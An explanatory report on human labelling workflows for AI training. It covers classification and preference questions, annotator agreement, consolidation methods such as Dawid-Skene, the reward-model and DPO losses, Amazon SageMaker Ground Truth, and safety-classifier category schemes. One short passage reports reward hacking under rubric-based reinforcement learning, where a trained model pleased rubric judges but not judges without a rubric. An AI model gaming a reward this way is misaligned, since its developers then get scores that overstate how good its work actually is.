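# Human labelling workflows for classification and preference data in generative AI training

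## What a labelling workflow is and how its output trains a model

Data labelling means asking people a fixed question about pieces of text, images or other material so that a machine-learning model can learn from their answers. Developers of generative AI use it mostly after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including text that nobody wants from an assistant, so its developer needs a record of what people consider acceptable and what they consider good. A labelling workflow is the series of steps that produces this record.

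Two kinds of question are especially common. In a classification question, a person called an annotator decides which category an item belongs to, for example whether a message is safe or unsafe. In a comparison question, the annotator decides which of two model responses to the same prompt (the text a user gives the model) is better. One annotator's answer on one item is an annotation, and the developer combines an item's annotations into a final stored answer, called a label.

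### From question to exported record

For example, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reprints an item from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. A user asks how to steal a car, the assistant refuses, and the user replies that they don't care about the law. Two candidate replies follow. Response A repeats that car theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft instead. Response B is a short argument that everyone is better off when people obey the law.

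The developer begins by choosing a question and its answer options. A developer building a filter for dangerous requests might ask whether the user wants help with a crime, and offer "yes", "no" and "unclear". One improving an assistant would show two responses and ask which is better. The options shape the data as much as the wording does. Dsouza and Kovatchev let annotators choose A, B or neither, and then asked for preference strength, meaning how much better the preferred response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a side, so the dataset records a preference the annotator did not have.

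Guidelines are the written instructions for answering the question. For the car item, they would have to specify whether a refusal with a practical alternative is better than a refusal with a moral argument. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" but deliberately left it undefined because they wanted personal interpretations. For programming items in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead told annotators to check that the code had enough comments and followed established style. Labels collected under detailed guidelines like these show how well responses meet a standard set by someone other than the annotator, rather than the range of opinion that open guidelines capture.

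The developer then selects the items to label. Unsafe messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample may give a safety classifier very few examples of the category that matters most, and developers often deliberately add more. For comparisons, the developer chooses the prompts and the models that write the responses. Lambert recommends using responses from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style, but acknowledges that there is little documented evidence for this.

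The items go to a workforce, which may be a public crowd, a vendor's staff or contractors, or the developer's own employees. Many projects admit annotators only after a test. Many also mix gold items, which have a known answer, in with the ordinary ones. For example, an explicit threat of violence could be a gold item with the agreed label "unsafe". Annotators who miss too many gold items receive more training or leave the project. Gold items can expose an error that all the annotators share, if the answer key is right. However, they tend to be easy cases, because hard cases often have no known answer. In comparison work, they are useful mainly where one response is plainly worse, for instance because it contains a factual error.

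Several annotators usually answer each item independently. When they compare two responses, the order can matter, because some people may favour whichever they read first. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, annotators preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. This gap probably reflects a real difference in the responses' quality rather than their order, because the same annotators also gave the first responses slightly higher marks when they rated each response alone, at a different time.

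Consolidation is the rule or algorithm that turns several annotations into one label. Suppose three annotators judge the car item on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, which runs from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better) and has no zero. They answer −3, −2 and +1. A majority vote gives "A is better". The average is −1.33, which rounds to −1, or "A is slightly better". Wang and colleagues' rule discards the item because its three closest answers lie more than two points apart. The same annotations can therefore produce a firm label, a weak label or no label, depending on the rule. Some platforms use algorithms that also estimate how reliable each annotator is.

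Export is the last step. A classification record holds the item and its category. A comparison record, in the format that Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes, holds a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Developers who collect rankings of three or more responses usually split them into pairs. Much information is lost at this stage. According to Lambert, most developers reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, and Wang and colleagues excluded from reward model training every item whose average rounded to zero. The resulting label is the same for a narrow majority as for a unanimous verdict.

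### Training on categories

A classifier is a model that gives each category a probability. Developers commonly train it with a cross-entropy loss. A loss is a number that measures how poorly a prediction fits the label, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. With two categories the formula is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe", $p$ is the model's probability for "unsafe", and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. With more categories, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled category.

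If the model gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 when it is "safe". A wrong label on a message the model had classified correctly therefore produces a strong correction in the wrong direction.

The same loss can train models other than safety filters. Lambert describes its use for outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution to a problem is correct, and for process reward models, which estimate the probability that each step of the reasoning is correct.

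### Training on comparisons

A comparison says nothing about either response alone, so developers need a way to get from "A beat B" to a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

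The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, so that its scores fit the comparisons. The loss for one comparison is

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the loser), $r_\phi$ the score from the reward model, and $\phi$ the model's adjustable parameters. Training minimises the average loss over all comparisons in the dataset. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the label records which response won instead of a category.

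If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, the formula predicts that annotators prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees and 1.31 if someone has reversed it. The slope of the loss, which governs how far training moves the scores, is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one. A reversed label therefore moves the scores about 2.7 times as far as a correct one, and the ratio grows as the gap between the scores widens. This is one reason developers put so much effort into removing bad annotations.

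In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the scores when the language model drifts away from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

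Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result. For any reward $r$, the language model that best balances reward against the drift penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Let $h(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the model is more likely than the starting model to write the response. Solving for the reward then gives

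$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\,\big]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\,\big]\Big)$$

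Here $h_\theta$ is $h$ for the language model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$, while the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one is $y_l$. The two models start out identical, so both values of $h_\theta$ are zero and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 50%. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training multiplies the probability of the preferred response by $e^5$, or about 148, and divides that of the other by the same factor. The difference inside the sigmoid is then $0.1 \times (5+5) = 1$, which again gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

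In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, DPO did at least as well as the standard reinforcement learning method, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Both methods can use the same exported preference records, so one labelling workflow can supply either. The reinforcement learning method also produces a separate reward model, which the developer can use to score responses that no annotator has seen.

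### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer. If two annotators each mark the same 100 messages as safe or unsafe, and their answers match on 80, their percentage agreement is 80%. This figure is easy to read but overstates how consistent the annotators are, because two people answering at random would also match on many items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

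$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each annotator marks 30% of the messages "unsafe", chance gives two "unsafe" answers on $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of items and two "safe" answers on $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then $0.22 / 0.42$, or 0.52. The annotators achieved about half of the agreement that chance had left open.

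Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. If two annotators each mark five of 100 messages as unsafe but never pick the same ones, they agree on 90% of the messages. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. For graded answers, researchers often use a weighted kappa. Its common quadratic form squares the distance between two answers, so a gap of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

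High agreement does not prove that labels are correct. Annotators can share a mistake, for instance when all of them miss the same false claim or are impressed by the longer response. They can also agree because the guidelines impose a wrong rule. When Dsouza and Kovatchev used language models as annotators, most pairs of models they compared reached a weighted kappa above 0.8 with each other, yet the models' labels matched human labels only moderately. These models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but high agreement would not prove accuracy even if the gap were smaller.

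Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers calculate them before or after removing disputed items. Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.43, and removing the most disputed items, about an eighth of the total, raised it to 0.72 without any annotator becoming more careful. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after discarding outlying annotations and high-disagreement items, and they name this filtering as one cause of the result. Figures calculated after filtering describe agreement in the finished dataset rather than how often people agreed when they first saw the items.

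### Why compare instead of score?

Developers could ask annotators to give each response an absolute score, such as 1 to 5. The usual argument for comparisons is that they produce better agreement and are less sensitive to individual bias, which *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) states for judgements of search results. One annotator may give a response a 4 and another may give it a 3, even when both would rank it the same way against a second response.

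The evidence is mixed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparing and rating them. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking for each method and measured how well the experts' rankings matched, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which would by itself favour comparisons, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

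Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a similar test on language model responses and found no such advantage. Their 33 graduate students rated and compared responses to 720 prompts. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. When the researchers derived a preference from each student's two ratings, it matched that student's direct comparison only 60% of the time, so ratings and comparisons seem to measure partly different things.

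The second experiment is closer to how developers train language models, although its open guidelines may have lowered agreement in both formats. Zhao and colleagues' experts judged each painting against about two dozen others, whereas a typical preference dataset has one comparison for each pair of responses. The claim that comparisons are more reliable is plausible for trained experts with shared criteria, but it is not safe to assume in general.

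Comparisons do not record whether the preferred response is good. If both responses contain dangerous advice, the less dangerous one still wins, and the exported record looks the same as one for two excellent responses. Comparisons within prompts also cannot establish whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the scale with ratings on which the experts closely agreed, and fixing the order with comparisons.

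Comparisons also don't record why an annotator preferred a response. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert points out that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own tastes to a single number. An annotator who chose response A in the car example may have liked the practical alternative or disliked being lectured, and the label "A" doesn't show which.

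### The place of human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer automatically against a known solution or a set of tests and reward the model based on the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as highly effective in those fields. Automatic checks can also produce comparison records without an annotator, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

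Many tasks have no such check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity and pace that no program can verify. For these tasks, developers increasingly use feedback written by models. Some have models act as annotators. Others use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A model judges a response against each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judging model.

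A rubric can also omit what people care about. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges who followed the rubric preferred the version of the model after training, while judges without a rubric preferred the version before training. Somebody still has to supply overall judgements to check a rubric against, and comparisons are one way to collect them. Comparisons can also be used to create rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from a dataset of comparisons, generates five candidate rubrics for each pair by default, and checks whether each rubric reproduces the original preference.

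Large developers still collect human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company engages paid workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (last updated July 2026) lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither document gives quantities, and Anthropic does not specify how much of the workers' output is used for training rather than evaluation. As Lambert writes, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

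## Classifying text on Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth

AI developers publish little about how they run their labelling, but companies that sell labelling tools have to document each step for their customers. Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, launched one such tool, Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth, in 2018, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Keeps Simplifying Labeling Workflows*. Customers supply text, images or video, write a question and choose who will answer it. Ground Truth sends out the work and combines the answers.

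AWS closed Ground Truth to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS plans no new features. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's public crowd of paid annotators, closed on 30 September, and some secondary reports wrongly state that Ground Truth closed then too. For example, Hansen's *Amazon Is Shutting Down Mechanical Turk and SageMaker Ground Truth*, a blog post from the annotation company Encord, gives that date for both. The mistake may come from wording like that in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), where one sentence extends the closure to Ground Truth and the next limits it to jobs that use Mechanical Turk annotators.

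### The manifest and the task template

A Ground Truth job begins with a manifest, a text file with one item per line. Each line is in JSON, a common format for storing named values. A text item goes under the name "source". For an image, the line instead gives the address of a file in Amazon's storage service, under the name "source-ref", as AWS's *Input manifest files* explains. The example in AWS's *Creating a custom worker task template* is a complaint about a train. Spread over three lines and slightly reordered, its manifest entry is:

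```json
{"header": "What emotion is the speaker feeling?",
 "source": "This train is really late.",
 "labels": ["angry", "sad", "happy", "inconclusive"]}
```

This entry includes the question and the categories because it belongs to a custom job, in which the customer designs the whole task. In Ground Truth's built-in text classification job, the manifest needs only the text, and the customer lists the categories in a separate file. In both kinds of job, the customer can add other fields, such as a message's date, and Ground Truth copies them unchanged to the output. No field can be longer than 20,000 characters, which could exclude a long conversation with a chatbot.

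The task template is a web page with gaps that Ground Truth fills from the manifest. For the train message, it has five parts:

| Part of the page | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| Heading | "What emotion is the speaker feeling?" |
| Text to classify | "This train is really late." |
| Categories | angry, sad, happy, inconclusive |
| Short instructions, in a sidebar | "Pick the term that best describes the sentiment of the tweet." |
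| Full instructions, behind a link | Work out which sentiment the author wants to express. If no category fits, choose "cannot determine". |

This sample code contains two mistakes that could easily occur in a real job. The full instructions refer to an option, "cannot determine", that is not on the list. Most annotators would probably choose "inconclusive" instead, but some might pick whichever emotion seems closest.

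The other mistake, which is harder to notice, is that the heading is about what the speaker feels, while the full instructions are about what the author wants to express. A furious passenger can still report the delay as a plain fact. An annotator who follows the heading might then choose "angry", while one who follows the full instructions might choose "inconclusive". Both would be following the guidelines, but in the data their disagreement would look like an error by one of them.

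The built-in job's template, shown in AWS's *Categorize text with text classification (Single Label)*, has space in the sidebar for the customer to describe each category and give examples. For example, a description of "angry" could specify whether a bare complaint counts. AWS lets customers leave the instructions in a custom template blank but advises against it.

### Choosing the annotators

The customer starts the job with a request that specifies the manifest, categories, template and workforce. Until September 2026, customers could choose from three workforces, one of which was Mechanical Turk, with more than 500,000 independent contractors. Customers who used Mechanical Turk had to set a price per task and declare that their data contained no personally identifiable information, as AWS's *Create a Labeling Job (API)* specifies.

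The two remaining choices are a private workforce and a vendor. A private workforce is a group the customer selects, such as employees or specialists in a field, and can divide into teams for different jobs. AWS's *Private workforce* gives the example of medical images, which need annotators who know the subject. A vendor supplies its own annotators, but the customer must still check that the vendor handles confidential data properly. AWS's *Subscribe to vendor workforces* also forbids customers from sharing protected health information with vendors' annotators. A railway company classifying real complaints, which may contain names and booking numbers, would find it simplest to use its own staff.

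The request also sets time limits. In one of AWS's sample requests, an annotator has an hour to finish a task, and tasks stay available for six hours. The customer can also set the job to stop automatically once annotators have labelled a given number of items or percentage of the dataset, which caps the cost.

### Routing the work

Ground Truth counts each annotator's work on one item as a task. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* gives an example in which the manifest has 600 items and the customer asks for three annotators per item, which makes 1,800 tasks. Three different people must answer each item, so no annotator can complete more than 600 tasks.

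The tasks wait in a queue. The customer sets a limit on how many items are open to annotators at one time, here 100, so each annotator sees up to 100 tasks. As annotators finish one set of items, Ground Truth releases up to 100 × 3 = 300 new tasks and continues until all 600 items have labels. The job therefore needs at least six releases.

The limit is 1,000 for jobs set up in AWS's web console, so all 600 items would go out together. A customer who starts the job from a program can choose any limit from 1 to 5,000. A low limit seems wise for a new template, because if someone notices a problem like the missing "cannot determine" option early and stops the job, only the tasks already released are affected.

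### How many annotators to pay for

By default, the console assigns three annotators to each text classification item. More annotators usually produce better labels but cost more. In a demonstration that used Mechanical Turk annotators to mark brand names in tweets, AWS set the price at 2.4 cents per task. At that price, the annotators' pay for 600 items is $43.20 with three annotators per item and $72 with five.

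The simplest consolidation rule is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore correct 89.6% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of annotators gives:

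| Annotators per item | Tasks for 600 items | Pay at 2.4 cents per task | Correct majority | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | $14.40 | 80.0% | 120 |
| 3 | 1,800 | $43.20 | 89.6% | 62 |
| 5 | 3,000 | $72.00 | 94.2% | 35 |
| 7 | 4,200 | $100.80 | 96.7% | 20 |

Each additional pair of annotators costs another $28.80 but corrects fewer labels than the previous pair. Going from one annotator to three costs about 50 cents for each error avoided, compared with about $1.04 from three to five and about $1.95 from five to seven. Three is a reasonable default on these assumptions, though a developer who needs very accurate labels might pay for more.

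With four categories, three annotators do slightly better than the table shows. Sometimes all three give different answers, and picking one at random is right about a third of the time. If annotators spread their errors evenly over the wrong categories, this raises accuracy from 89.6% to about 91.7%.

The assumption of independent errors matters much more. Some messages are hard for everybody, such as a sarcastic "Great, another delay", which may lead most annotators to the same wrong answer. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on the easy three-quarters of the messages and only 35% of the time on the rest. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 80%. With two categories, though, a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time, and a majority of five 80.8%, because additional annotators make a wrong majority more likely on the hard messages. Better guidelines, with an example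 of sarcasm, would help more than adding annotators.

### Weighing annotators by their accuracy

A majority vote also treats all annotators as equally reliable. In an example from AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, two annotators label a photograph "owl" and a third labels it "falcon". A majority vote gives "owl", even though the first two annotators are right 60% of the time and the third 80%.

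Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a different answer. Suppose that these are the only two options and that they are equally common. If the bird is an owl, the first two annotators are right and the third is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072. If it is a falcon, the first two are wrong and the third is right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The probability of "falcon" is then

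$$\frac{0.128}{0.072 + 0.128} = 0.64$$

and the probability of "owl" is 0.36. The stronger annotator is probably right, despite losing the vote.

This result depends on having only two categories. Suppose the same three annotators classify the train message into one of four categories, and the two weaker ones choose "sad" while the stronger one chooses "angry". Independent mistakes are less likely to match when there are more categories, so the weaker annotators' agreement is better evidence. If their errors are spread evenly, the probability is 0.59 for "sad" and 0.35 for "angry". The stronger annotator would have to be right more than 87% of the time to overrule the other two. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because "angry" is easier to confuse with "sad" than with "happy". A good consolidation method should therefore account for which mistakes each annotator tends to make,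 as well as how often they make them.

AWS's example also assumes that the annotators' accuracy is known. In a real job it usually isn't, and neither are the correct labels. If the developer knew the labels, they could count each annotator's errors, and if they knew the errors, they could calculate the most probable labels. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates both together. Ground Truth uses a modified version for its built-in text and image classification jobs. The code in AWS's *Understanding Annotation Consolidation* works as follows:

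1. Give every category the same probability for each item, which is 0.25 with four emotions. Assume that every annotator is right 70% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the wrong categories, so that each wrong answer has a probability of 0.1.
2. Estimate the labels. For each item, take each category in turn, suppose that it is the true one, and calculate how probable the annotators' answers would then be. Multiply the result by how common the category is in the whole dataset, and rescale so that the probabilities for each item add up to one.
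3. Estimate the annotators' errors. Using the probabilities from step 2 in place of the unknown true labels, count how often each annotator gives each answer for each true category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates almost stop changing, or for at most 20 rounds. Then give each item its most probable category, and record that probability as the confidence.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$p_i(c) = \frac{\pi(c)\,\prod_j M_j(c, a_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \pi(k)\,\prod_j M_j(k, a_{ij})}$$

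where $p_i(c)$ is the probability that item $i$ belongs to category $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the estimated share of items in that category, $a_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer on item $i$, and $M_j(c, a)$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $a$ when the true category is $c$. The sum in the denominator runs over all the categories. The table of values $M_j$ is annotator $j$'s confusion matrix.

Suppose two annotators call the train message "angry" and one calls it "sad". In the first round, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 for "angry", 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 for "sad", and 0.001 for each of the other two emotions. After rescaling, "angry" has a probability of 0.84 and "sad" 0.12. Step 3 then counts this item as 0.84 of a correct answer for each of the first two annotators and 0.12 for the third. If the third annotator usually agrees with colleagues on other items, their estimated accuracy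 still rises, and in a later round their answer may outweigh the other two.

AWS's main modification is in step 3, where the code mixes each annotator's counts with a simpler table based on that annotator's overall accuracy and the average accuracy of all annotators. The simpler table gets most of the weight. With four equally common categories, the counts for a particular category contribute only about a seventh of the final estimate, however many items the annotator has labelled. This keeps the estimates stable, but they never fully reflect an annotator's tendency to mistake "sad" for "angry", for example.

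The method has no correct answers to check against, which is a more basic limitation. Because all annotators start with the same assumed accuracy, the first estimates follow the majority, and annotators who agree with others then get more weight. This can identify one careless annotator among careful ones, but if only one annotator recognises sarcasm, the method will count that person's correct answers as errors and give their labels less weight. Gold items that include sarcastic messages could reveal the problem.

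### The 302-image test

AWS tested its modified Dawid-Skene method on 302 bird photographs with known correct labels, each labelled by five annotators. The method labelled 273 photographs correctly (90.4%), compared with 272 (90.1%) for a majority vote.

This difference shows almost nothing about which method is better. Dawid-Skene was right on two images that the majority vote got wrong, and the majority vote was right on one that Dawid-Skene got wrong. If the two methods were equally good, Dawid-Skene would still win at least two of three such disagreements half the time. The majority vote also breaks ties at random, and AWS thinks an unlucky tie-break explains its extra errors. Both methods got another 28 images wrong. According to AWS, these were some of the hardest, and annotators often confused parrots, sparrows and canaries. Clearer guidelines on telling these birds apart would probably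 have improved this dataset's labels more than any change of consolidation method.

The evidence for weighting is better when there are fewer annotators. With two annotators, a majority vote is no better than a single annotator, because a random draw settles every disagreement. AWS found that its method reduced errors by 20% in this case, since it could estimate which annotator was more reliable. AWS simulated groups of fewer than five by repeatedly drawing random samples from the five annotations for each image, so this evidence still comes from one small set of photographs. AWS mentions larger differences on other datasets but gives no figures. It expects the greatest benefit when items are difficult and annotators differ widely in skill, so a small team of trained employees may gain little from the method.

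### The output record

When the job finishes, each line of the output file contains the original manifest entry and its label. If the train message went through the built-in text classification job, the record would look roughly like this, following the format in AWS's *Labeling job output data*:

```json
{"source": "This train is really late.",
 "emotion": "0",
 "emotion-metadata": {
   "class-name": "angry",
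   "confidence": 0.84,
   "human-annotated": "yes",
   "job-name": "train-messages",
   "type": "groundtruth/text-classification",
   "creation-date": "2026-10-05T09:30:00"}}
```

The label is "0", the position of "angry" in the list of categories, counting from zero. If a second job lists the same emotions in a different order, "0" may refer to a different emotion, so a developer who merges the two datasets should use the category name in the metadata instead.

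In AWS's example of the custom version of the job, the label field is empty. Ground Truth consolidates the answers in a custom job only if the customer supplies a function to do it. Otherwise, it stores the individual annotations and adds a link to them.

AWS advises customers to use the confidence score only to compare items within one job, for example to find the least certain labels and review them. A score of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of such labels are correct, because annotators can share a mistake. If only one annotator labels an item, the score is always 0.00, because there is nothing to consolidate.

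The output record doesn't show how the annotators' answers differed, but Ground Truth keeps each answer in another folder, along with the annotator's identifier and the time they spent. In AWS's example, an annotator submitted a task 43 seconds after accepting it and spent 40.5 seconds working on it. A developer needs these files to find people who answer implausibly fast, calculate kappa, or consolidate the annotations again under another rule.

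### Labelling part of the data automatically

Paying three annotators per item becomes expensive for many thousands of items. For its built-in classification jobs, Ground Truth can train a model to label the easier items and send the rest to people. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which items people label next. Automated labelling needs at least 1,250 items, and AWS recommends 5,000 or more, so the 600-item example would be too small.

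Suppose a railway company has 10,000 messages. Ground Truth first sends a random sample of them to annotators. It trains a classifier on part of the labelled sample and tests it on the rest, the validation set. For a dataset of this size, the validation set is 10% of the messages, or 1,000.

For each validation message, the classifier gives a category and a confidence score. Ground Truth compares these answers with the annotators' labels and looks for a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of the classifier's answers are expected to match. Customers cannot change the 95% requirement. The classifier then processes the unlabelled messages. Ground Truth accepts the classifier's answers that reach the threshold and sends a batch of low-confidence messages to annotators. It adds their labels to the existing ones, updates the classifier and repeats the process until every message has a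 label or the job reaches a limit, such as the budget for human annotation.

AWS has advertised savings of up to 70% from automatic labelling, but the customer also pays for training and running the classifier. The savings should be largest when most messages are easy and similar to each other, because the classifier can then label more of them with high confidence.

The 95% requirement applies to how often the classifier matches the annotators, not how often it is right. Suppose there are two categories and the annotators label 90% of the messages correctly. A classifier that matches them 95% of the time could have an accuracy anywhere from 85%, if it differs from them only where they are right, to 95%, if it differs only where they are wrong. If most annotators misread sarcasm, the classifier will learn to misread it too, and its mistakes will count as correct on the validation set.

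Overall accuracy can also hide failure on a rare category. AWS describes the requirement as a single accuracy figure and doesn't mention figures for each category. If only 4% of the messages are "sad", a classifier that never chooses "sad" can still be 96% accurate. This may not matter much for emotions, but the same thing can happen in a safety dataset where 4% of messages are dangerous.

The loop also often misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Only low-confidence messages go back to people, so if the classifier is sure that "Great, another delay" is a happy message, no annotator will see it. The initial random sample offers some protection, but it may contain few such messages. A model later trained on the dataset would then learn the wrong label as if it were correct.

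The metadata field "human-annotated" shows which labels came from the classifier, so a customer can send a random sample of those to annotators. Checking 500 messages with three annotators each would cost $36 at the earlier price of 2.4 cents per task. If 4% of the messages were "sad", the sample would contain about 20 of them, enough to detect a classifier that never assigns that label. AWS recommends a similar check on a random sample before using the classifier in production without further training.

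## Labelling conversations as safe or unsafe

Chatbot developers often run a second, smaller model that screens conversations for harmful content. This safety classifier reads the user's prompt, the chatbot's response or both, and estimates whether the text belongs to a harmful category. The developer can block messages it flags, or use it to remove harmful text from a future model's training data. Safety labels are harder to collect than labels for a topic such as train complaints, because harmful messages are rare in ordinary conversations and people disagree about what counts as harmful.

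*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. That system is now old, but the paper describes in unusual detail how rare items were found and checked. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public dataset of 34,248 items. The dataset is still in use; *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) tests a new classifier on it.

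### Category schemes and borderline cases

OpenAI chose five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided the first three into levels, some of which are harmless:

| Category | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Content involving minors; acts that could be illegal; other erotic content | Medical or sex education material |
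| Hateful content | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral descriptions of violence in context |

Annotators use the harmless levels for text that only looks harmful, such as a sex education leaflet. Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, but they give no figures. The scheme still can't settle every case, since "I will kill you" counts as violence even though the same sentence might be acceptable in a novel.

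Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories. Besides those in OpenAI's scheme, they include illegal weapons, controlled substances, privacy, criminal planning and profanity. An item can belong to several categories, but annotators are instructed to choose the smallest set that fits. Each category's definition lists what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. For example, it can explain how crimes happen, but not in enough detail to guide someone in committing one.

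Annotators choose "Needs Caution" if they are unsure whether a text is toxic or lack the context to decide. The guidelines give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke or a frightened accusation. They also tell annotators to judge the whole context instead of individual words, and to notice whether the text makes them uncomfortable. OpenAI, by contrast, tried to keep such personal reactions out of its labels.

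When a harm fits no core category, annotators choose "Other" and either pick a description from a list of suggestions or write their own. NVIDIA's researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine additional categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorised advice.

### Why random sampling fails

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a developer pays for 10,000 annotations, one per message. The sample will contain about ten harmful messages, though by chance it could easily contain as few as four or as many as 16. If the developer sets aside a tenth of the messages for testing, the test set will contain about one harmful message. With three annotators per message, the same budget covers 3,333 messages, about three of them harmful.

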